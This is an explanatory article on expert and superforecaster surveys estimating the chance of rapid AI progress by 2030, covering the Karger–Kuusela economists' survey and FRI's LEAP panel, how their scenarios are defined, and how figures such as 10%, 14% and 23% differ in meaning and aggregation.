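# Expert probability estimates for rapid AI progress by 2030: how they are built and what should update them

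## The surveys, the forecasters and their headline figures

Forecasts of rapid progress in artificial intelligence (AI) estimate how likely AI systems are to surpass people at most cognitive and physical work by a given date, which is the end of 2030 in the surveys discussed here. Researchers can't measure that likelihood directly, so they ask economists, staff of AI companies, policy analysts, and forecasters with a good record in other fields. Respondents read three descriptions of what AI might be able to do by then, labelled "slow", "moderate" and "rapid", and say how likely each is to prove accurate.

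Two projects supply the main figures. One is a survey of economists and four other groups in the winter of 2025–26. The economists gave the rapid scenario an average probability of 14%. The other is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), whose members answer new questions every month and have given higher figures. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which runs large forecasting surveys, was involved in both.

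### Who asked, and who answered

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) presents the economists' survey, which ran from October 2025 to the end of February 2026. Ezra Karger works at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, which published the working paper, and Otto Kuusela works at FRI. The forecasts are the respondents' own, and the Federal Reserve has not endorsed them.

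The researchers cared most about economists, since the questionnaire was largely about growth, employment and wealth. The final sample has 69 of them. In its own summary, also titled *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute calls them "leading economists", which is a little generous, since only two came from the separate category of Nobel laureates and other famous names that the researchers invited. Another 24 work on the economics of AI, and 43 on growth and technological change more broadly.

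The other groups are smaller, except for the public. They include 27 people from companies that build or apply the most advanced AI models and 25 from American think tanks and research bodies that work on AI policy. Karger and colleagues usually pool these 52 as "AI experts". There are also 38 superforecasters, people with a documented record of unusually accurate forecasts. Most earned the label by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in a given year of a geopolitical forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency. An online panel company supplied 401 members of the general public.

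The reliability of the figures depends partly on who did not respond. The researchers contacted 4,866 experts, and 147 (about 3%) completed the survey, which took eight hours on average and paid experts $100 an hour. The economists who completed it were younger and more often European than those invited. Karger and colleagues reweighted their answers by experience and continent to compensate, which changed the results little. But this reweighting cannot correct the 14% if economists who find AI exciting were more willing to spend a working day on the survey, regardless of their age or continent. Nobody knows whether such a bias exists or in which direction it would shift the estimate.

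*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) introduced LEAP, a three-year panel that surveys experts and the public each month on what they believe about AI's capabilities, adoption and effects. It began in the summer of 2025 with more than 300 experts (computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers), about 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. The initial 68 economists were prominent in the economics of AI, and four in five were professors. Of the 76 industry members who completed the first three waves, 20 worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia.

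A panel surveys the same people more than once, so when their average moves, researchers can check whether individuals changed their minds. With separate surveys, the average may move only because different people replied.

### The figures for the rapid scenario

Between 9 February and 2 March 2026, LEAP's members answered a shortened version of the economists' questionnaire. Karger and colleagues compare the two sets of answers in an appendix, and the table draws on that comparison.

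| Group | Economists' survey, mean | Economists' survey, median | LEAP, February 2026, median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 14.0% | 10% | 20% |
| AI experts (industry and policy) | 16.1% | 15% | 23% |
| Computer scientists | no separate group | no separate group | 15% |
| Superforecasters | 12.6% | 10% | 15% |
| General public | 18.1% | 19% | 20% |

Every group in the economists' survey judged the rapid scenario the least likely of the three. On average, the economists gave moderate progress a 47.4% probability and slow progress 38.6%. Estimates vary more within each group than between groups. The middle half of the economists' estimates for the rapid scenario runs from about 7% to 20%, a wider range than the gap between any two groups' averages.

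The jump from 10% to 20% among economists is harder to explain. Karger and colleagues suggest that the make-up of the samples may explain the differences between the surveys, and that timing may have contributed, since some of their respondents answered months before LEAP's did. The make-up of the samples could matter here because LEAP's economists study AI for a living and most of the 69 do not. Economists' much smaller share of LEAP's experts cannot explain a difference between two groups of economists. The public's median barely differs between the surveys, which is weak evidence against timing, though people who follow AI less closely would also react less to a few months of news.

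The two projects' published figures also come from differently worded questions. The number most often attached to LEAP is 23%, from its first waves in 2025. After readers objected to the original presentation, FRI revised both its report and its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, to present the 23% as an expected share, meaning the percentage of panelists whom respondents expected to choose the rapid scenario. An expected share is not a probability, so the 23% is not directly comparable with the economists' 14%.

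### How to read a probability forecast

A subjective probability is a number that expresses how strongly someone expects something. It makes an everyday expectation, such as that a friend will "probably" be late, definite enough to compare with others and check later. A 14% chance is about one in seven, slightly less likely than rolling a six with a die. Someone who holds that belief should be only mildly surprised if the event happens.

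The table has two columns for the economists' survey, one for the mean (the sum of the answers divided by their number) and one for the median (the middle answer). It is correct to say either that economists gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance on average or that the typical economist gave it 10%. The mean is higher because a minority gave a good deal more than 10%. Similarly, if five people put the chance of rain at 5%, 5%, 10%, 10% and 40%, the median is 10%, but the 40% answer raises the mean to 14%.

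When a question asks for a quantity or a date, forecasters can give percentiles to show their uncertainty, which a single number doesn't show. For example, a commuter might put the 10th percentile of her travel time at 25 minutes, the 50th at 35 and the 90th at 60. She expects the trip to take less than 25 minutes one day in ten and more than an hour one day in ten. The range from the 10th to the 90th percentile is called an 80% credible interval, and it should contain the true value 80% of the time.

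Any of these forecasts can be unconditional, taking every possibility into account, or conditional, assuming that a stated event has happened. Suppose the commuter's bus fails to come one morning in ten. She has a 40% chance of missing her train if the bus fails to come and a 2% chance if it comes. Her unconditional chance of missing the train is 0.1 × 40% plus 0.9 × 2%, or about 6%. Karger and colleagues asked for both kinds of forecast, checked each person's answers for contradictions, and wrote back to respondents whose answers were inconsistent.

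Percentiles and conditions often come together. In the spring of 2026 FRI asked LEAP's members about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as a commercially available system that outperforms strong professionals at nearly all their non-physical work, in every such occupation, for at most five times the cost of the human labour. The results, in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), have the median expert giving an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the same experts put a 25% chance on its happening by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. A headline could fairly say "experts expect AGI by 2050", and many readers would hear an even chance. But the 50% holds only inside the 80%. Multiplying the two gives roughly 40% by 2050, and 20% by 2039. (Roughly, because the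 median of one question and the median of another need not come from the same person.)

Conditional forecasts are also easy to mistake for causal claims, but B can be likelier given A without A causing it. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* gives the example of asking how a Democratic election win would change the chance of a stock market crash. The questioner wants to know the effect of the win, but whatever produced the win may also have unsettled the market. In the commuter example, snow may have stopped the bus, and it also slows the walk to the station. Karger and colleagues give a similar warning about their own results, because a world with rapid AI progress probably differs from a slow one in ways other than its AI.

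Calibration is the usual test of whether someone's probabilities are meaningful. A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, about 14 in every 100 events to which she gives a 14% chance happen. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) summarises an analysis of about one million questions with known answers. Forecasts on four platforms generally matched how often events occurred, but they were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas. Superforecasters are also good at distinguishing events that will happen from those that won't. In research by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, they did this as reliably 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters did 60 days ahead, according to the Hindustan Times article *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

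It would be rash to assume that record carries over to forecasts of AI in 2030, because 300 days is a much shorter horizon than the four or five years in these surveys. The outcome in 2030 also won't show whether any economist is well calibrated, because it is a single event. If the rapid scenario happens, an economist who gave it 20% will have assigned the outcome twice the probability that a colleague who gave it 10% did. If it doesn't, the colleague will have assigned the outcome 90%, compared with the first economist's 80%.

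### Why anyone asks people at all

An insurer can estimate the chance of a house fire by counting past fires. Nobody can do that for the rapid scenario, because AI has never surpassed people at most work and there is no set of comparable years in which it did or failed to. Past technologies help with parts of the question, such as how long firms take to adopt a new tool, but they don't provide a frequency for the event itself.

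Computer scientists test what AI systems can do, and economists model how capable machines would affect output and wages. A claim about AI's effect on the economy needs both, plus a view of diffusion, the spread of a technology through firms and households. Karger and colleagues argue that economic forecasts about AI are therefore always joint forecasts of capability and diffusion, and that public debate tends to conflate the two. Even careful calculations can produce very different estimates. In one they review, AI adds about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth, and in another it adds 0.5 to 1.3, depending on how many tasks AI can profitably take over and how quickly firms adopt it.

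The survey by Karger and colleagues has each person consider AI's capabilities and its economic effects separately. It told respondents that the three scenarios describe what AI can do, and that regulation, social norms or the difficulty of fitting new systems into existing workplaces could delay its use. It then asked for economic forecasts under each scenario. An economist who expects little growth because AI will disappoint gives different answers from one who expects very capable AI but slow adoption by firms, even if their overall growth forecasts agree. Earlier surveys could not distinguish these two views. For example, a survey of 2,778 AI researchers, which Karger and colleagues cite, produced a median date of 2047 for AI outperforming people at all tasks, but that date doesn't show what would happen to the economy afterwards.

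The survey provides a definite starting point and records the reasons for it, but its estimates are still judgements rather than measurements.

### The date on the figures

The figures in the table are already old, since the economists' survey closed at the end of February 2026 and LEAP's matching wave closed on 2 March. AI has advanced since then. The organisation METR measures the length of tasks that AI systems can complete by how long the tasks take skilled humans. When FRI opened its spring wave on 20 April, for example, the longest software task that any system on METR's chart could finish with 80% success was about an hour and a half. On 8 May, before the wave had closed, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

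LEAP's later waves give only partial evidence of how expectations have changed. In that same spring wave, LEAP repeated a question from the previous summer about how important AI will have proved by 2040, on a ten-point scale that places electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. Among members who answered both times, the average rose slightly, from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. But the question concerns AI's impact on society by 2040, and changes on this scale do not convert into percentage points for the rapid scenario in 2030.

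The next two waves mostly used the scenarios as conditions for other forecasts. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), covering 19 May to 10 June, the median expert expects the FBI to record $70 billion in cybercrime losses in 2031 if progress is rapid and $46 billion if it is slow. The institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, on the wave of 16 June to 7 July, reports a forecast that annual deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria will fall to 500,000 by 2050 if progress is rapid, compared with 1.65 million if it is slow. Experts can make these conditional forecasts however likely or unlikely they think rapid progress is.

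AI systems could also provide quick estimates. In September 2026, an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup, a forecasting competition, for the first time, the Hindustan Times reported. An FRI analysis from July 2026 suggested that AI forecasters had matched superforecasters on an evolving set of questions. However, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when FRI tested them about a year before Astral Codex Ten wrote on the subject. The specialists the blog consulted thought that AI systems still trailed the best superforecasters on conditional questions.

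Anyone who wants a figure for late 2026 has to start from the winter's answers and adjust them. The size of the adjustment depends on what the forecasters already expected. An economist who said 14% in January presumably expected AI to improve during the year. If it improved at the pace she expected, that alone gives her no reason to raise her estimate to 20% in December.

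## What "rapid progress" means in these forecasts

The economists' 14% is the probability they gave that the rapid-progress scenario would describe AI at the end of 2030 better than two other scenarios. Karger and colleagues summarize that scenario as AI surpassing people at "most" cognitive and physical tasks, though they write "many" in the abstract. The scenario text uses neither word. It describes AI that can compete with the best human minds and workers, and can surpass them, followed by a long list of examples.

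### The three descriptions side by side

The table condenses those examples. Each column describes what AI can do by the end of 2030.

| Domain | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Writes literature reviews like a capable PhD student; breakthroughs still come almost entirely from human labs | Automated labs with human assistants quickly improve solar cells or fusion components, without revolutionising them | Shrinks years of research to months, weeks or days; produces tailor-made cancer cures |
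| Software work | About half of freelance jobs that take an experienced person 8 hours | Almost all freelance jobs of up to 5 days | No human freelancer outperforms AI |
| Creative work | Decent short stories; novels need heavy rewriting; a song on a par with an ordinary major-label release | Novels that a publisher could release after normal editing; a song on a par with the best releases | A novel worthy of a Pulitzer, and its film version; an album worthy of the top Grammy |
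| Agency | Well-defined errands of up to an hour; books a family holiday | Runs projects lasting several days, with suppliers and budgets; rebooks the holiday when the weather turns | Negotiates the novel's contracts and manages the publishing house as well as a very good chief executive |
| Robots and vehicles | No car drives itself everywhere; robots make coffee and load dishwashers in some homes, slowly and with some help | Cars drive themselves anywhere a person could; robots do those chores in any US home at human speed | Robo-taxis are 99.9% safer than human drivers; robots work in any home in the world and fix the plumbing |

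The scenarios become more demanding in different ways from row to row. In software, the jobs lengthen from about one working day in the slow scenario to five in the moderate one. The rapid scenario doesn't use job length and instead compares AI with the best freelancer alive, so a system that beat 99 freelancers in 100 would still fall short. For robots, the slow and moderate scenarios involve nearly the same chores but differ in how many homes the robot can handle and whether it needs help.

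No single row amounts to rapid progress. The "automated coder" that some modelled forecasts aim at, for example, would settle only the software row.

### When a capability counts

Karger and colleagues set two conditions for treating a capability as achieved, and both exclude impressive demonstrations that nobody could use for real work.

The cost condition compares computing costs with what a suitable professional earned in 2025 for the same amount of time. If a freelance programmer charged $60 an hour, an AI system that works on a job for eight hours could use up to $480 of computing. The wording leaves unclear whether the limit stays at $480 if the AI finishes the same job in ten minutes, or falls to ten minutes' pay, which is $10. Most people would probably compare the cost of the whole job. The condition covers only computing costs, so a household robot with very expensive hardware could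 still count if running its software cost no more than a cleaner's wage.

The required reliability depends on context, but typically AI has to be at least as reliable as the people who do the task for a living. To meet the slow scenario's software item, a system therefore has to complete about half of eight-hour jobs dependably. A system with a 50% chance of completing any given job doesn't qualify, because a professional who failed that often would lose clients.

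A system that nobody uses can meet both conditions, so the rapid scenario could come true in a year when most offices still work much as they did in 2025. A model that a company keeps to itself would also count in principle, though outside experts could hardly take it into account if they didn't know it existed.

### Who decides, and how the hard cases fall

Somebody has to say in 2030 which description came true. Karger and colleagues asked respondents to imagine a panel of AI experts, economists and policy specialists at the end of that year, each choosing the scenario that best matches the world. The forecast is the probability that a given scenario will be the most common choice. (LEAP's 2025 question, with the same scenarios, asked for expected shares instead.)

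The "best matches" standard leaves panelists room for judgment. Suppose that by December 2030 AI outdoes every programmer and does years of science in weeks, while household robots still need a tidy kitchen and someone standing by. The research and software rows fit the rapid scenario, and the robot row fits the slow one. Karger and colleagues warned respondents that some capabilities might advance faster than others, but gave them no formula for combining the rows. A panelist who counts rows might well choose rapid, while one who gives physical work half the weight might choose moderate as a compromise. If the panel split 48% for rapid, 45% for moderate and 7% for slow, rapid would win. If two panelists in every hundred moved from rapid to moderate, moderate would win, even though AI capabilities were exactly the same.

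So respondents had to forecast expert opinion as well as technology, and Karger and colleagues instructed them to allow for both. Respondents also divided 100 points among research, problem-solving, creativity, agency and robotics according to which would matter most for the economy, but those points don't affect which scenario is chosen. An economist could consider robotics the most important item and still expect the panel to overlook it.

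Whether a ban affects the rapid-progress scenario depends on when it passes. If robo-taxis can already drive safely anywhere when every government forbids them, that capability still counts towards rapid progress. If governments ban them earlier and companies never build such a car, there is no capability to count.

The best-match rule also covers outcomes outside the range of the three descriptions. If AI had stopped improving in 2025, the panel would have to choose slow, because it is the slowest of the three. The 38.6% that economists gave to slow progress therefore includes any chance they saw of stagnation. Similarly, the panel would choose rapid if AI went far beyond the rapid description.

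The boundary between moderate and rapid matters most for the 14%. An outcome counts as rapid if AI ends up closer to the rapid column than to the moderate one, even if it can't do everything in the rapid column. A world with superb AI scientists but no prize-worthy AI novels could therefore qualify. The probability that every item in the column comes true should be below 14%, probably far below. Economists' growth forecasts for the rapid scenario have the same ambiguity, since one economist may have pictured a world just over the boundary and another a world far past it.

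### The objection that even "slow" is fast

LEAP used the three scenarios before the economists' survey did. Within days of LEAP's first report, Yarrow Bouchard criticized the scenarios in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, a November 2025 post on an effective altruism forum. Bouchard argued that the slow scenario already describes something close to AGI. Respondents who expected much less had no option that matched their view. Bouchard would have preferred a lowest scenario in which AI more or less stagnates, or improves only a little, until 2031.

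Bouchard later put the chance of AI reaching even the slow scenario's capabilities by the end of 2030 at well under one in a thousand, in a comment on *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, a post by the pseudonymous blogger titotal. The supporting evidence was mostly about robots. Forecasters on the website Metaculus expected a reliable general household robot in mid-2032, and a Morgan Stanley analyst known for his optimism thought a humanoid robot for household chores was about a decade away.

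This evidence is weaker than it looks because both forecasts concern general-purpose robots, whereas the slow scenario needs only a machine that makes coffee and deals with the dishwasher, in some homes, slowly, and with occasional human help. On software, LEAP's own members hold a very different view from Bouchard's. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that in spring 2026 the median expert gave a 50% chance that AI would complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2030, and the median superforecaster expected it by 2028. Benchmark tasks like these tend to be tidier than freelance jobs, but a probability below 0.1% is still hard to reconcile with these forecasts.

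One of the LEAP report's authors replied to Bouchard in the forum, speaking for himself and not for the institute. He said that "best matching" lets the slow scenario cover anything slower and the rapid scenario anything faster, and that he trusted the panel to understand this. He added that the question was not meant to explore the extremes, that other LEAP questions covered a wider range, and that more scenarios would have lengthened an already long survey, when tired respondents give worse answers. He agreed that the published results should have included the words "best matching" and said he would have them added. He also said some people had complained of the opposite problem, that AI had already achieved the slow scenario. Another participant found that hard to believe, given what the scenario requires of AI in software and office work.

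The reply resolves the logical complaint, since one of the options does cover a stagnant world. Bouchard's remaining worry was anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to drift towards whatever the question presents. If every option involves a good deal of progress, respondents may come to regard that as normal, even if they know the rules of the question.

The wording of a question can affect the answers. Bouchard cited an earlier survey by the institute in which the median estimate of the risk of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percentages, but 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X" after seeing examples of rare events. The LEAP author objected that tiny probabilities are a special case, which seems right, since few people have an intuitive sense of the difference between one in a thousand and one in a million. A 14% estimate is unlikely to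 be off by anything like that factor. But if unsure respondents gave every listed option a substantial probability, a fourth option for stagnation would have taken some probability from the other three, including rapid progress. Measuring how much would require asking the question both ways. The LEAP author said that the panel was testing such effects.

Karger and colleagues gave the economists another possible anchor, this time a numerical one, by showing them preliminary results from LEAP's first wave at the end of the scenario question. On average, 361 experts had expected 29.8% of the panel to choose slow, 47.9% moderate and 22.3% rapid. The economists' own average for moderate was almost identical, at 47.4%, while their averages were eight or nine points higher for slow and lower for rapid. This pattern would appear if the economists started from LEAP's numbers and adjusted them to suit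 a more sceptical view, but also if they simply agreed about moderate progress. Either way, the two surveys are less independent than they would seem if reported separately.

### Other events with similar names

These percentages and forecasts of "AGI" or "human-level AI" use quite different definitions, and the forecast dates vary with the definition. News reports often quote them together as if they all referred to the same event.

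LEAP's AGI question of spring 2026 is stricter than the rapid scenario in some respects and looser in others. It has no robotics requirement, but AI must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every desk occupation. AI can cost up to five times as much as the human labour, so the limit for the programmer's $480 job would be $2,400. The system also has to be on sale, so a model used only inside a laboratory wouldn't count. Experts and superforecasters both gave an 80% chance that AGI will arrive before 2100, with median years of 2050 and 2047 respectively.

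AI Impacts, a research project that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, asks about "high-level machine intelligence", which means machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. The latest round dates from December 2024, and its results came out in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the survey, researchers gave a 50% chance of such machines by 2042, five years earlier than in the 2023 round. They gave 2098 as the year when machines could take over every occupation.

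Those two answers come from the same survey but are 56 years apart. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every job. AI Impacts doesn't know why the answers differ so much, but its researchers offered some guesses after the 2023 round, when the gap was 69 years. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science continues without serious disruption. The question about occupations followed a series of questions about particular jobs, which may have reminded people how much a job involves. Some respondents may also have pictured employers replacing their staff, though the question asked only whether that would be feasible.

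Metaculus has two questions on when AI will pass particular tests, one for "weakly general AI" and one for the "first general AI system". As of 26 July 2026, the forecasts were August 2028 for the weaker system and October 2032 for the stronger, which has to pass a robotics test. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, finds the Metaculus definition of AGI too strict in some ways and too loose in others. Robotics lags behind other parts of AI, so a system could do most remote jobs and still fail. But the definition doesn't require long projects or new scientific ideas, so a system could also pass without being able to do most remote jobs.

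| Event | What AI has to do | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| Rapid scenario | Fit the rapid description better than the moderate one, robots included | 14% by the end of 2030 (economists' mean) |
| AGI in LEAP | Beat strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 80% before 2100; if so, 2050 (experts' median) |
| High-level machine intelligence | Do every task better and more cheaply than people | 50% by 2042 |
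| Automation of all occupations | Be able to take over every occupation | 50% by 2098 |
| "Weakly general AI" on Metaculus | Pass a set of tests | August 2028 |
| "First general AI system" on Metaculus | Pass harder tests, including robotics | October 2032 |

Averaging the dates in the table is misleading because the result depends on which questions are included. The five years average exactly 2050, which looks like a consensus with LEAP's experts, but without the question about occupations the average falls to 2038. The LEAP date, unlike the AI Impacts dates, is also conditional on AGI arriving this century.

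The forecasters also differ. AI Impacts invited researchers who had published in six leading AI venues in 2023, and about one in ten replied. Portfolio notes that staff of the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less in such venues. According to 80,000 Hours, Metaculus attracts people who are unusually interested in AI. In 2022, 33 superforecasters gave a median estimate of a 25% chance that AI would meet the Metaculus definition by 2048. That was before ChatGPT, so some of the difference between their forecasts and those of today's Metaculus users must be due to the date, though it isn't clear how much.

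In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report that language models largely drafted and researchers checked, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) write that the framing of a question can move estimates by roughly 10 to 15 years, even when the definition stays the same. They also caution that definitions don't explain all the disagreement, because people who work in the same organisation and look at the same data still reach very different conclusions.

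In LEAP's surveys, rapid progress by 2030 seems about as likely as AGI by 2039, even though the rapid scenario includes robots and AGI doesn't. The February 2026 medians for the rapid scenario were 15% to 23% among LEAP's groups of experts, and the spring answers implied about 20% for AGI by 2039. The best-match rule may explain much of this, since one desk job that AI couldn't do would rule out AGI, while the rapid scenario only has to fit better than the moderate one. Or people may give earlier answers when the question names a near date than when they have to name a date themselves. The published medians aren't enough to separate these explanations.

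Under a loose enough definition, AGI already exists. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22.3% of the 103 researchers polled by the news site Cybernews in October 2026 said that AGI exists now. The poll defined AGI as a system that matches a well-trained person on a wide range of intellectual tasks, including some it wasn't trained for.

Some of these forecasts can still be compared, because one event implies another. Machines that did every task better and more cheaply than people would fit the rapid scenario, so they can't be more likely by 2030 than the scenario itself. In the 2023 round of the AI Impacts survey, researchers gave such machines a 10% chance by 2027. To be consistent, they should give the rapid scenario more than 10%, since it is easier to reach and has three more years to happen. LEAP's AGI allows no such inference,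 because AI could do every desk job in the world and the 2030 panel could still disagree about whether it could handle household tasks such as loading a dishwasher.

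## What the published percentages measure

The four figures given so far for the rapid scenario (10%, 14%, 20% and 23%) all concern the same description of AI. The 10% and 14% are two summaries of the same 69 answers, the 20% comes from a different group of economists, and the 23% comes from a different question.

| Figure | Who answered | When | What they forecast | Summary used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
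| 10% | 69 economists in the economists' survey | October 2025 to February 2026 | Chance that "rapid" will be the panel's most common choice | Median |
| 14% | The same 69 | The same months | The same chance | Mean |
| 20% | 54 economists in LEAP | 9 February to 2 March 2026 | Reported as a chance, like the two above | Median |
| 23% | LEAP's experts | Summer 2025 | Percentage of the panel that will choose "rapid" | Mean |

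In February 2026, the median AI expert in LEAP also gave the rapid scenario 23%. This figure is easy to confuse with the 23% from 2025, but it should be compared with the 20% in the table instead.

### Shares of the vote and chances of winning

In its first wave, LEAP asked what percentage of the panel would choose "rapid", which is like asking what share of the vote a party will get. Karger and colleagues instead asked how likely "rapid" was to be the most common choice, which is like asking how likely the party is to win.

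Suppose a forecaster is certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid". The other 77% will choose one of the two remaining scenarios, so at least one of those will get 38.5% or more. Her expected share for "rapid" is therefore 23%, but her probability that it comes first is zero.

Another forecaster sees a 25% chance of an AI breakthrough, in which case he expects 70% of the panel to choose "rapid", and a 75% chance that AI falls well short, in which case he expects 7% to choose it. His expected share is 0.25 × 70% plus 0.75 × 7%, or 22.75%. That is almost the same as the first forecaster's, but he gives "rapid" a 25% probability of being the panel's most common choice.

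The gap between the expected vote share and the probability of winning can be wider still. With three options, the winner needs at least a third of the votes, because three shares below a third can't add up to 100%. If *p* is the probability that "rapid" wins, its expected share must be at least *p* × 1/3, even if nobody chooses it when it loses. An expected share of 23% therefore allows any probability from zero to about 69%. Few people would hold the belief needed to reach 69%, which is that "rapid" will probably win with barely a third of the votes and will otherwise get none. If a winning scenario usually gets 60% of the votes, the maximum falls to 38%.

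The two headline averages could even reflect the same belief. Suppose an expert gives "rapid" a 14% chance of winning and expects it to get 65% of the votes if it wins and 16% if it loses. Her expected share is 0.14 × 65% plus 0.86 × 16%, or about 23%. She would have answered 14% in the economists' survey and 23% in LEAP's first wave. A losing share of 16% is plausible, since experts already disagree about what current systems can do, and some will probably still disagree in 2030. So the drop from 23% to 14% is no evidence that the economists were more sceptical than LEAP's experts, though they may have been.

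The LEAP question is also ambiguous about which number to give. Someone asked what percentage will choose "rapid" can reasonably answer with either the average over all the possibilities or the most likely outcome. For the forecaster who expects a breakthrough or a clear failure, the average is about 23% and the most likely outcome is 7%.

### How the 23% stopped being a "chance"

The first version of *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, released on 10 November 2025, presented the figure as a 23% chance that the world would most closely mirror the rapid scenario. The same passage described the question as a forecast of what the average panelist would say, which is yet another event.

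Yarrow Bouchard added the objection about shares on 20 November, in an edit to *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*. Bouchard compared the 23% to an election forecast. A model that expects Joe Biden to get 55% of the vote may well give him an 80% or 90% chance of winning, but nobody can work out that chance from the vote share alone. Similarly, two panel members who were 51% and 99% sure that 30% of the panel would choose "slow" would have given LEAP the same answer.

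In the exchange under Bouchard's post, one of the LEAP report's authors had already defended the use of probabilities. He appealed to "intersubjective resolution", which means that when no agreed fact can settle a question, it is settled by what other people will say. The method is practical because researchers can count the votes in 2030 and reward the members who came closest. He conceded that some people find it unintuitive.

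Bouchard replied with an example in which the percentage a forecaster gives is not the probability of the event. Suppose researchers ask what percentage of volcanologists will say in 2050 that a certain Icelandic volcano has erupted. Volcanologists would nearly all agree on whether it had, so a forecaster who thinks an eruption has a 51% chance should answer 100%, and one who thinks it has a 49% chance should answer 0%.

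That follows only if forecasters report the most likely share. If they average over the possibilities, the example supports the LEAP author. A 51% chance that everyone says yes and a 49% chance that nobody does give an expected share of 51%, which is also the probability of an eruption. The two quantities are equal only if experts will be unanimous afterwards, and they surely won't be about three long descriptions that each mix science, novels and dishwashers.

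The 23% can still be read as the probability that a panelist picked at random in 2030 will choose "rapid", but hardly any reader of the original report would have understood it that way.

By 2 December the institute had changed the wording, and Bouchard gives much of the credit to titotal, who later published a full explanation of the error. The new wording is accurate, but the old answers still aren't probabilities. Converting them would require knowing how likely each member thought each possible share was.

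### From 4,866 invitations to 14%

The economists' survey avoids this problem because the researchers asked for the probability directly. How far readers can rely on the resulting 14% depends on who answered and how the researchers combined the answers.

Karger and colleagues aimed to recruit 50 economists who study AI, 50 who study growth and technology, and 50 famous ones. Members of the first two groups needed a PhD in economics or a related field, a job as an economist at an organisation in an OECD country, and either 300 citations or a place at one of the world's top 100 economics institutions. For the famous group, they invited every living winner of the Nobel Prize in economics and other prominent economists.

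Ninety economists finished the survey, and Karger and colleagues kept 69. They had screened part of the invitation list with an early version of an AI system, which let through some people who may not have met the criteria. After the survey closed, they ran a better version, added information that assistants had collected by hand, and removed those who didn't qualify. The criteria concerned people's careers, not their forecasts, which reduces the risk that removing respondents after they had answered steered the result.

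The researchers then checked each person's answers for consistency. The three scenario probabilities had to add up to 100%. Forecasts for the economy also had to fit together, so an economist who expected growth of 2%, 2.6% and 3.3% in the three scenarios couldn't expect 4% overall. If people didn't revise inconsistent answers, the researchers discarded the forecasts that failed some of the checks and kept those that failed others. The totals before and after these checks differed only slightly.

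The researchers then weighted the answers to better match the invitation list. North Americans made up 35% of the economists who took part but 55% of those invited, so each North American's answers counted more, by a factor of about 1.6 if location were the only adjustment, and each European's counted less. The researchers also adjusted for years of experience. Weighting changed the rapid-scenario results only slightly. The median is 10% both in the weighted results and in the comparison with LEAP, which appears to use unweighted answers, while the lower quartile moves from 7.3% to 6.7%.

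The remaining choice is how to summarize 69 people's answers in a single number for each scenario. A few high answers can pull up a mean, but the means for the three scenarios add up to 100% because each person's answers do. The economists' means are 38.6%, 47.4% and 14.0%, while their medians of 38.3%, 50% and 10% add up to only 98.3%. The LEAP report used means for its scenario question for this reason, though it used medians nearly everywhere else.

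### Two ways to combine ranges

For growth and some other outcomes, the economists gave a 10th, a 50th and a 90th percentile. There are two common ways to combine such ranges. One is to take the median of everyone's 10th percentiles, then do the same for the 50th and 90th. The other is to fit a full probability curve to each person's three numbers and average the curves, which produces a pooled distribution.

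Suppose one economist's 80% range for growth is 1% to 3% and another's is 3% to 5%. Averaging the ranges percentile by percentile gives 2% to 4%, which is as narrow as each economist's own range and doesn't reflect their disagreement. If both have bell-shaped beliefs, pooling their distributions gives a wider 80% range, about 1.3% to 4.7%, because it includes both their individual uncertainty and their disagreement.

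The survey's own results show the same effect on a smaller scale. For growth in 2025–2029 under the rapid scenario, the median economist's range is 1.2% to 5.5%, and the pooled range is 1.2% to 6.4%. Karger and colleagues use medians for their main results and pooling to study disagreement. They cite research showing that an average of several well-calibrated forecasts isn't itself well calibrated, and other research suggesting that combining percentiles may be more accurate.

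This also matters for the scenario probabilities, although nobody gave percentiles for those. A mean of probabilities is the simplest kind of pooled distribution. The mean of 14% is the chance of rapid progress if you draw an economist at random from the weighted sample and use their forecast. Such averages tend to be too close to 50%, because each forecaster knows something that the others don't. For an unlikely event, that is a reason to prefer the median of 10% to the mean. The reason is weak because it assumes that the forecasters are well calibrated, and nobody knows whether these economists are.

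### What could have distorted the answers

Non-response is potentially the largest problem. Only about 3% of the invited experts took part, so the average for the whole group depends almost entirely on the views of those who didn't. If they would have said 8% on average, the average for all invited experts would be close to 8%, whatever the respondents said.

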